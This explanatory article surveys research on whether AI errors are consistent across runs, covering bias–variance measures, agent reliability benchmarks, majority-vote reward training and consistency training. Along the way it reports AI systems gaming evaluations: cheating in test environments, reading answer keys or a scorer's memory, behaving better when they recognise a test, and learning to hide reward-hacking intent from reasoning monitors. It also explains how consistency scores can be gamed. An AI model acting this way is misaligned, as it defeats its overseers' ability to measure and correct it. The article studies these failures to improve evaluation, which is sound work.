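Comparing runs could become better or worse at detecting mistakes as models improve, depending on which mistakes disappear first. If the mistakes that change from run to run disappear first, a second run will repeat most of the remaining ones, and comparing the runs will miss them. Experiments on this seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. For example, a larger model can vary less from run to run even while that variation makes up a larger share of its error.

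### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They measure consistent failure as bias, the part of a model's error that repeats across runs, and erratic failure as variance, the part that changes from run to run. On each question,

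error = bias² + variance.

Error-incoherence is the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if all of the model's error repeats from run to run and 1 if none of it does.

Splitting error into bias² and variance is simplest for coding tasks, where a run either passes or fails a test. If a share p of runs pass, the error is 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Suppose an agent attempts two tasks with one test each. It passes the first test in nine out of ten runs and never passes the second.

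| Task | Runs that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Second | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Both | | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.09 |

Error-incoherence is 0.09/1.10, or 0.08. With pass-or-fail tests, it is also the chance that a fresh run passes a test that an earlier run failed. The agent fails 11 of these 20 runs. Ten failures are on the second task, which a fresh run would fail again, and one is on the first, which a fresh run would pass with probability 0.9. The average chance of passing is 0.9/11, which is also 0.08. Error-incoherence is therefore one minus the quantity Popov and Littlewood calculated for redundant software, the chance that a second version fails given that the first did.

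The main results for multiple-choice questions use a different split between bias and variance. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that a sample gives to the right option. Hägele and colleagues take the geometric mean of the samples' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, as the model's typical answer. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Bias² is the divergence between the right answer and the typical answer, and variance is the average divergence between the typical answer and the individual samples. A sample that only names a letter gives the other options a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so the calculation replaces each zero with about 10⁻¹².

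### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments date from summer 2025 and cover Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family. The models answered GPQA and MMLU questions, attempted the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and filled in questionnaires about topics such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Each model produced at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and drew three samples with each, so the samples were not all exact repeats.

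The clearest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Those questions were also harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question at the median length. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two were about equally accurate. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

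The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. On easy questions, errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest group, they became less consistent because variance fell more slowly than bias, but the trend was noisy. Gemma 3's errors also became less consistent with size on the hardest questions, but Llama 3's did not.

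Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as models learning the right goal sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps. However, the models always picked the most likely token and the runs started from different points, so this variance did not come from repeating the same task.

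### Accidents or wrong goals?

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake during training, where they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. They therefore see relatively more need for research on reward hacking.

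*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes this inference because a ratio doesn't show how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, but that wouldn't be a reason to think it harmless. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would be perfectly "coherent". In the revised version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues explain that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. That is a fair defence of the measure, but judging how dangerous a model is requires knowing both what its errors look like and how often they occur.

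The post also objects that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that pretend to share their developers' goals while working toward others. A schemer would appear as bias only if it pursued its goal during the test, because it would then keep steering toward the same unwanted outcome. If it behaved well whenever someone might be watching, the test would record only its unintentional mistakes, which could be as erratic as any other model's.

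Rare misconduct would also count as variance, whatever its purpose. If an agent causes harm in a fraction h of its runs, the error is h and the variance is h(1 − h), so error-incoherence is 1 − h. Claude Fable 5.2 would score 0.93 in the environment where it cheated in 7% of runs, and o3 would score 0 on the task where it cheated every time. The cheating in that 7% of runs could still all serve the same end, so a high score shows that harm is intermittent but doesn't show that it is accidental.

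The paper also argues that language models are dynamical systems, and that systems that act as optimizers of a fixed goal are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. The LessWrong post replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers don't pick systems at random, and they are working hard to build agents that can solve long, difficult problems.

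The post's criticism about model size is largely justified. Gemma 3's error-incoherence on MMLU fell as the model got larger in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. In the experiment where models imitated an algorithm, the smaller models missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they had a different goal, so their bias is poor evidence about misalignment.

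The result on reasoning length is stronger, but it may reflect the questions rather than the models. On a hard question, a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. Samples with longer reasoning would then spread over more answers even if the extra reasoning did not make the model more erratic. Splitting the samples at the median length controls for a question's overall difficulty but not for this effect.

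One of the paper's authors conceded in a reply on the LessWrong post that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The author also agreed that some of the writing, especially in the blog post, overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised abstract replaces "incoherence" with "error-incoherence". In the blog post, Hägele and colleagues changed "evidence" about future failures to "a piece of evidence" and added a warning that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target, which limits what it can measure about hidden goals. They kept the comparison with industrial accidents.

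### Other measures of the same answers

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the answers behind the model-size results and found a more basic problem. When each sample is a single letter, the typical answer is almost identical to the most common one. If the most common answer is right, bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance, no matter how rarely the model is wrong.

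| Nine samples on a three-option question | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| Right eight times, wrong once | 1.000 |
| Same wrong answer eight times, right once | 0.125 |
| Each option three times | 0.940 |

A model that is nearly always right scores higher on error-incoherence than one that answers at random. Over a whole test, error-incoherence is roughly the number of samples that differ from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. It can therefore rise just because a model stops being consistently wrong.

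The same thing happens in the coding version. If a better agent passes the second test in the earlier example every time and does as well as before on the first, the variance stays at 0.09 but the error falls to 0.10, so error-incoherence rises from 0.08 to 0.90.

Graham and colleagues applied four other measures to the same answers:

- the entropy of the answers
- how often two samples disagree
- how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer
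- how often the model misses a question that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of MMLU and on GPQA, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Larger models were therefore more consistent even on the questions where error-incoherence had seemed to rise.

The larger models' runs would disagree less often, so an operator would see fewer alarms, but a rise in error-incoherence means that a second run would expose a larger share of the remaining mistakes. That rise doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has become more erratic. This objection applies less easily to the result on reasoning length, because the longer and shorter samples for each question were about equally accurate.

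Graham and colleagues also object that a consistent model can have good reasons to vary its answers, because the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference between the options. To rule out both explanations, they wrote 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They sampled 20 answers to each and had another model group the answers into incompatible positions. Across 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of questions, depending on the model.

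Models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour contradicted themselves much more. When asked to describe itself, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities in 20 answers, while the original always took the same position. The inconsistency may come from the narrow training itself rather than from misalignment. Models trained on politically slanted economics answers were also less consistent, but became as consistent as the original when the training included ordinary data. Graham and colleagues warn that studying such models may reveal little about a model that is misaligned in a coherent way.

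### Fifteen agents on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency over whole agent runs. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They had the agents attempt each task five times, using 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that involves web browsing and working with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

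Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency barely improved. Agents tended to take similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs have more room to differ, but they did not test this explanation.

Rule violations, in contrast, fell markedly. A language model checked the runs for breaches such as changing a booking without authorization or failing to verify a customer's identity. The newest models committed the fewest, and their most common breach was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Safety therefore improved without a matching gain in consistency. Scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public version of the results, also show that a more consistent agent can break the rules on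 more tasks. One agent has an overall consistency of 0.76 and kept to the rules on 84% of tasks, while another has a consistency of 0.70 and kept to them on 97%.

The comparison between older and newer models is uneven. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with their default sampling. Many of the newer models are reasoning models, so this could hide some improvement in consistency. The effect may be small, because Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding agents' benchmark scores varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual setting.

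Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton have also corrected two problems in their earlier results. Their original formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to every task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. On GAIA, agents could find the answer key, either in a file they had access to or on websites that hosted a copy. After correcting these problems and adding newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they report the same overall trend. Those two models were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

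The weakest and strongest agents can also have similar consistency scores on the tracker. The least accurate agent has a higher outcome consistency than ten of the other 14, because it fails most tasks every time. Outcome consistency is one minus four times the average variance, so we can use it to calculate the variance and then error-incoherence.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
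|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Error | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The most accurate agent varies slightly less from run to run than the least accurate one, but its error-incoherence is three times as high. The same data could therefore support the claim that more accurate agents are more consistent or that their errors are less consistent.

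The same calculation gives error-incoherence values between 0.06 and 0.25 for all 15 agents. These values are about a fifth too low, because five runs understate the variance. After correcting for that, a fresh run after a failed one would still succeed less than a third of the time. The scores don't show whether the repeated failures were alike.

Consistency seems to rise once an agent solves most of its tasks. The four agents with success rates above 74% also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, from 0.81 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from that and that harder benchmarks will keep appearing.

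### Which mistakes disappear first

Tan and colleagues found that consistent errors made up a larger share of all errors in larger models. Hägele and colleagues report the opposite for the hardest questions. Both findings can be true, because a model can improve in different ways. The table shows a hypothetical agent attempting 100 tasks, along with two more accurate successors.

| Agent | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong | Success rate | Error-incoherence |
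|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50% | 0.10 |
| Successor that wavers less | 56 | 4 | 40 | 58% | 0.02 |
| Successor that solves new tasks | 70 | 20 | 10 | 80% | 0.25 |

The successor that varies less from run to run resembles the larger models that answered trivia and science questions in Tan and colleagues' study. A larger model may have learned more facts and so guess less often, but still repeat the same misconceptions. Larger models' errors were also more consistent on the easy MMLU questions in Hägele and colleagues' study.

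On a hard reasoning problem, a small model may fail every time, a larger one may succeed on some runs, and a still larger one may succeed on all of them. A model's results vary from run to run on problems at the edge of its ability. As the model improves, its results become consistent on some of these problems and begin to vary on others that it used to fail every time.

The successor that solves new tasks is better for an operator because it fails less often and a second run exposes more of its failures. The successor that varies less between runs would be right on 58% of tasks, but its runs would almost never disagree. In an average set of 100 runs, 40 of its 42 failures would be on tasks it always gets wrong.

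### Results on later models

Tests of newer models mostly suggest that stronger models are more consistent. *LEAF* (2026) tests whether models that control robots notice and fix their own failures. When fresh agents attempted a task that the model had already failed, two attempts either both succeeded or both failed in 90% of pairs for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5.

In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), agents worked on long AI research problems, with three runs each. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 in average score but only 0.122 in best-of-three score. Weaker models could therefore produce competitive solutions but did so less reliably. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) also reports less variation in stronger models. Its evidence is weaker because, in each group of six runs for the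 weaker model, GPT-5-mini, five used different versions of the agent program and only one was a true repeat.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) ran coding agents five times on each task and found that models with similar success rates can differ greatly in consistency.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with full credit | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| Tasks with full credit at least once | 36 | 47 |
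| Tasks with full credit on all five runs | 15 | 9 |
| Average standard deviation within a task, in points | 7.3 | 13.6 |

Opus 5.5 earned full credit slightly more often but was much less consistent. It earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but on 38 of those it did so in only some runs. Claude Fable 5.1's scores varied even more between runs of the same task, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, yet its overall benchmark score was the most stable of any model's because the variations on individual tasks cancelled out. A steady benchmark score is therefore not evidence that an agent behaves consistently.

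Inconsistency remains common among recent models. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of programming inside a game engine, the success rate is about 31 percentage points lower when all five runs must succeed than when only one must. The models rank in nearly the same order under the stricter requirement as they do on single attempts (rank correlation 0.90).

Tasks that an agent never solves can account for most of its failures. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) ran one agent eight times on each of 150 tasks. The agent succeeded in 68% of runs. It solved 77 tasks every time, 45 some of the time and 28 never. Those 28 tasks accounted for 224 of the roughly 384 failed runs, or 58%.

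## How can a consistency criterion be met without better behaviour?

An agent can become perfectly consistent by always failing at tasks it used to solve occasionally. Suppose it succeeds at one task in 70% of runs and at another in 30%. Its accuracy over the two tasks is 0.5. Its outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, is 0.16 on both. If the agent instead always takes its likelier outcome, it solves the first task every time and never solves the second, so its consistency rises to 1 while its accuracy stays at 0.5.

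| | Original agent | Always the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.16 | 1 |
| pass^2 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| pass@2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a fresh run succeeds after a failed one | 42% | 0% |

Accuracy is unchanged, but consistency has risen from very low to perfect. Even pass^2, the chance that two runs both succeed, has increased. An operator who compares runs to find mistakes is worse off, because a second run would have exposed 42% of the original agent's failures and now exposes none.

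Making an agent more consistent can increase harm. Suppose an agent causes harm in 60% of runs of one task and 10% of runs of another, an average of 35%. If it always produced the more likely outcome for each task, it would cause harm in every run of the first task and none of the second, raising the average to 50%.

### Changing the score without changing the agent

An operator can make any agent perfectly consistent by saving its first answer to each task and returning that answer on every repeat. Expected accuracy stays the same, and any mistake in a saved answer is repeated every time. Removing the randomness from the model has a similar effect if the environment also stays the same. The arithmetic routines that Thinking Machines Lab used produced 1,000 identical completions, and would have done so even if the completion had contained a false statement.

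Using fewer runs also tends to raise the score, because a few runs can agree by luck. If an agent's true success rate on a task is p, its expected outcome consistency over k runs is (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/k. The original two-task agent has a true score of 0.16, but it would score 0.33 on average with five runs per task and 0.58 with two. With one run, every agent scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can game reliability metrics. They ran every agent five times, so their comparisons between agents are fair, but a pass mark for consistency would mean little unless the number of runs were also fixed.

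A looser definition of "the same" raises the score too. In the kettle example, the agent refunded $40 in three runs and $60 in one, and passed the case to a human in the fifth. The agreement score is 0.6 if we compare the amounts, 0.8 if we compare only whether the agent gave a refund, and 1 if we compare only the first tool call. Larsen's results depended heavily on how partial compliance was counted, and Liu's on how answers were grouped.

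Rabanser and colleagues' overall consistency score gives equal weight to outcomes, paths and resources. They suggest leaving out paths for open-ended creative work, where variety may be welcome. This exception is reasonable, but a developer could use the same freedom to drop whichever component scores worst.

A tester can also raise consistency through the choice of tasks. If they add eight tasks that the two-task agent always solves, its outcome consistency rises from 0.16 to 0.83. Eight impossible tasks would have the same effect on consistency, although accuracy would be 0.1 instead of 0.9. On GAIA, Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency usually rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder, although we might expect it to be lowest on tasks of medium difficulty. A harder test can therefore make an agent look more consistent.

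Faulty tasks can also raise consistency without better behaviour, because an agent that fails every time on a task with a wrong answer key counts as perfectly consistent. This may be why removing the 24 airline tasks with known errors raised accuracy throughout Rabanser and colleagues' tests but did not reliably raise consistency.

An agent can also become consistent by doing less. One that passes every kettle refund to a human will do the same thing on every run, and it will never pay a thief. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the human's time costs. A milder option is to let the agent act only where its runs agree, and report consistency only for those tasks. In the hundred-task example, requiring three runs to agree gives perfect agreement on the answered tasks, but the agent leaves 29 tasks unanswered and 12% of its answers are still wrong.

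### Rewarding the most common answer

Training can have much the same effect as always taking the likelier outcome. A majority-vote reward is a training signal that rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples gave. Developers use it because it doesn't need an answer key. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, describe a typical version:

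1. The model answers a question 16 times.
2. The most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right.
3. Each answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that question. It makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, but eight of the 16 samples give 12, five give 15 and three give something else. The samples that give 12 earn 1 and the rest earn 0, so the average reward is 0.5. Training then makes the model more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 15, and 12 will probably lead by more in the next round. Once all 16 samples give 12, every reward equals the average, so training on this question no longer changes the model. If 12 had been the right answer, the same process would have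 taken the model from being right half the time to being right every time.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could satisfy a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every maths problem. Rahman and colleagues later saw this happen with science questions. After 846 training steps, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 g of water to reach a certain concentration, it worked out the right answer, 68.4 g, but gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for a question about the top speed of a wheel, then answered 0. All its samples agreed, so both answers earned the full reward.

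The model's accuracy improved for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps. In Rahman and colleagues' main experiments, only models with extra training in maths made lasting gains from majority-vote rewards. A Llama model's rewards kept rising while its performance on maths got worse. A related reward, based on the model's confidence in each token it writes, led to collapse in every setting.

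Rahman and colleagues did get majority-vote rewards to work for a different version of Llama. They first trained it on solutions that spelled out the reasoning, and the gains were larger if it had also trained on 52 billion tokens of maths text. Training on solutions without the reasoning was not enough, even with the maths text. The effect of rewarding agreement therefore depends heavily on the model's earlier training.

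In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked agreement and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on problems from the AIME 2024 maths competition. Agreement rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with rewards for correct answers. Accuracy stopped improving soon after agreement reached its upper limit at around step 125. The table shows the model's accuracy on this and two other sets of maths problems.

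| Problems | Before training | Majority-vote reward | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The last column is an upper limit, because the model trained on the test problems and could have memorized some answers. Still, we would expect this pattern from a reward that amplifies the model's most common answer. Rewarding majority-vote answers produced 67% of the gain from rewarding true answers on MATH-500, where the model was already right most of the time, but only 26% on AIME 2024.

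Yang and colleagues tried to prevent premature agreement by giving less weight to questions with very few distinct sampled answers. Combined with a better voting method, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 22.1% to 23.5%.

### Why majority votes often work

Majority-vote rewards nonetheless improved accuracy on all three sets of problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains why wrong labels often do little damage. Each training step combines the updates from many questions and applies the total to the same parameters. In the paper's experiments, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as the other wrong labels.

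Suppose each question contributes a small push in a direction they all share, plus a push in its own direction. With 256 questions, the shared pushes add up to 256 times the size of one. The unrelated pushes partly cancel, so their total is only about √256, or 16, times the size of one. If label errors are unrelated to each other, a large enough batch makes them unimportant.

Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the updates from majority votes with those from true answers. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After they corrected for noise from the choice of questions, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for all five models. They then corrupted the true labels of one model's responses in two ways, by flipping labels at random and by flipping those of the longest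 correct and the shortest incorrect responses.

| Labels flipped, approximately | Cosine, flipped at random | Cosine, flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The two values above 1 reflect sampling error, since a true cosine can't exceed 1. Random errors had no measurable effect on the direction of training, but a similar number of errors that followed one rule could reverse it.

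Training on other questions can even correct a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with majority-vote rewards and tested it on 134 hard, held-out maths problems. At first, the model's most common answer was wrong on 66 problems. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling alone would produce.

Training on true answers still gave a better model, especially when judged by its most common answer. On all of MATH-500, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on true answers. But it raised the accuracy of the most common answer among 64 samples by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points from training on true answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give on one attempt the answer that would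 previously have won a vote. This helps a user who asks once, but it also means that the model's samples disagree less often while its most common answer is wrong almost as often as before.

These results are compatible with the collapses. Wilson and colleagues used short training runs, and they expect trouble when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, because the errors can accumulate. Yang and colleagues trained repeatedly on one small set of problems. Rahman and colleagues drew batches of 64 from 1,024 questions, so their model had seen each question about 30 times by step 500.

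Wilson and colleagues also expect majority votes to work badly where many questions share a misconception. Reward hacking may be a similar case, although they didn't test it. A coding agent that writes code to fit the visible tests can do so on every problem, so rewarding it for consistency could reinforce this behaviour.

### How a wrong answer becomes permanent

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied which answer a model settles on during majority-vote training. They trained three models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with ten options. In most runs, they trained the model on a single question until one option's probability reached 95%.

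When two options start close together, the winner depends on chance in the first few rounds of sampling. In the simplest version of Hwang and colleagues' theory, the option that starts in second place wins if random noise exceeds the initial gap. This happens 31% of the time when the gap is half the standard deviation of the noise, but only 2% of the time when it is two standard deviations.

In a real network, making one option more likely also changes the scores of the others, which can favour the runner-up. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to predict the winners more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes.

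In their experiments, no other option overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 settled questions when training continued for 300 steps. At the start of training, one model's leading option was wrong and its runner-up was right on 113 of the 500 questions. Repeated samples at that point would have given an operator some warning when the two options were close. After training, nearly all the samples would agree, whichever option had won.

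Hwang and colleagues suggest using their predictions to decide which questions need a human-written answer before training starts. But their method covers only single-letter answers, and they didn't test models that reason at length.

### Training for the same answer to different prompts

A majority-vote reward compares answers to the same prompt. Consistency training, as Google DeepMind uses the term, aims to make a model behave the same way across prompts whose differences should not matter. Irpan, Turner and colleagues applied it to sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion, and a jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that the model complies.

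The simpler of the two consistency training methods first has the model answer a clean prompt, such as a plain multiple-choice question. It then trains the model to give the same answer when the prompt includes something misleading, such as the user saying they prefer a wrong option. The other method trains the model's internal activity, rather than its answers, to match across the two prompts.

Training on answers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally, and training on answers did so without lowering accuracy on a broad test of knowledge.

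The main drawback was that the model refused more harmless requests. After training on answers, Gemini answered 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, and jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time on average across two tests. With the internal method, it answered 88.3% of those requests, but jailbreaks succeeded 38.1% of the time. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training data would reduce these refusals.

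Consistency training improved behaviour here because the researchers chose what the model should be consistent with. For the jailbreak experiments, they kept only cases where the model refused the clean request and complied with the disguised one. If a model complied with the clean request and refused the disguised one, the same training would teach it to comply with both, and consistency would rise just as much. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their methods could make a model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse.

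Irpan and colleagues speculate that training on answers also makes a model's responses less varied, because the model learns to reproduce specific wording. If so, disagreement between repeated runs of the same prompt could become a less useful warning sign, even when the training has improved the model's behaviour.

Developers can also combine majority votes with rewording, using the most common answer to one wording of a question as the label for another. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *JURY-RL* that this often makes training more stable but usually only delays reward hacking. A model that answers 0 to every question will still match the label, because it also answers 0 to every rewording.

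### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave consistently well in the test but differently in use. In peralice's experiments, adding one line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that a test measured behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. If we count a run without cheating as a success, the line also raised outcome consistency from 0.10 to 0.74. We have no reason to expect either improvement to last when the line is absent.

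Running a recognisable test more times can't solve this problem. Suppose an agent cheats in 10% of runs when it believes the task is real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of test runs, it will cheat in only 1% of all test runs. A hundred test runs would then have a 37% chance of containing no cheating, whereas a hundred runs that the agent believed were real would almost certainly contain some. The rule of three would give a correct upper limit on the cheating rate in the test, but that limit would not apply to real use.

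Models can also mistake real use for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they treated the real internet as part of one. A model that behaves acceptably only when it believes its actions are real can do damage if it makes this mistake.

Training against a visible sign of misconduct may remove the sign but leave the misconduct. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI penalized a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to reward hack. The model learned to hide its intention and kept reward hacking. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

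That result concerns written reasoning, but a developer who penalized disagreement between runs would face a similar risk. The agent could improve its score by choosing the same course of action every time, whether or not it was a good one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. The article doesn't require repeated runs to give the same result, so an agent whose accuracy stayed at 90% could arguably meet the consistency requirement even if it failed on different tasks each time. An agent that always failed would not comply, because the article also requires an appropriate level of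 accuracy.

The article does not set a minimum score for consistency or accuracy. Providers must state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. They can still choose tasks and definitions that may raise a score without better behaviour.

Article 15 also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must limit the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' future inputs. This arguably applies to an agent that trains on majority votes among its own answers while in use, since a wrong majority answer would become the label for the next round of training.

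These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, as the trade association Leaseurope reports in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

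Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organization could also set its own minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before moving from a pilot to full use. They worry that good scores could be used to justify releasing an agent too early. A minimum for consistency alone would let through the agent that always fails one of its two tasks.

### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to check whether answers are right. Chen and colleagues added such a check to majority-vote training for maths. Their method takes the most common answer and tries to prove it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If the proof succeeds, the method rewards the samples that gave this answer. If it fails, the method favours the best-supported of the remaining answers over the most common one.

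In the example where eight samples give 12 and five give 15, training on a plain majority vote would reinforce 12. There should be no valid proof of 12, so training with the proof check would favour 15 instead. Across three models, the method performed about as well as training on true answers when the model had one attempt, and it produced more varied solutions. The method needs only one proof attempt per question.

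The check depends on an accurate translation of the problem into Lean. It sometimes penalizes right answers, because the translation or the search for a proof can fail even when the answer is right. Most agent tasks can't be translated into Lean. For a refund, an operator could instead compare the final database with the correct end state, and separately check whether the agent verified the customer's identity.

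The agent must not be able to tamper with the check. For example, o3 took the right answer from a scorer's memory. A second model can check the agent's work when there is no answer key, but only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

Varying the inputs makes it harder for an agent to pass a consistency test by memorizing or repeating an answer. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of each task, for example by renaming database fields, changing the order of results or making tools fail. They note that this also makes it harder to look up the answers online. They also recommend repeating tests over time, because the systems around an agent change.

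Some of the variations should change the right answer. Rewording the kettle request should leave the refund at $40, but raising the shop's limit to $50 should raise the refund to $50. An agent that pays $40 in every version is consistent, but wrong when the limit is $50. Comparing answers across different questions can reveal errors even without an answer key. A tester who looked only at repeats of the sucrose question would see perfect agreement, but if the agent gave the same answer to the question about the wheel, something would obviously be wrong.

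Keeping the test tasks and scoring rules secret stops developers from tuning an agent to them and keeps them out of the training data. A model may still recognise a secret test if the scenario seems artificial. OpenAI's method of replaying recent conversations with a new model should help, since the prompts come from real use. Testers can also vary how obvious the test is, as peralice did. A large change in behaviour would suggest that consistency in the more obvious version is a poor guide to real use.

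Anyone who publishes a consistency score can make it harder to game by reporting the following alongside it:

- accuracy, and the rate of harmful actions as a separate figure
- the share of tasks on which the agent abstained
- what counted as the same result
- the number of runs per task
- how many tasks the agent always solved, sometimes solved and never solved

With these figures, the agent that always produces its more likely outcome would no longer look like an improvement, because its accuracy would still be 0.5 and one of its two tasks would have moved from "sometimes solved" to "never solved".

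An operator who wants to use disagreement between runs as a warning sign has a reason not to train the agent to be consistent. If such training is worthwhile for other reasons, the operator can first save repeated runs of the agent. Tasks on which those runs disagreed are good candidates for a human check, even if the agent gives the same answer every time after training.
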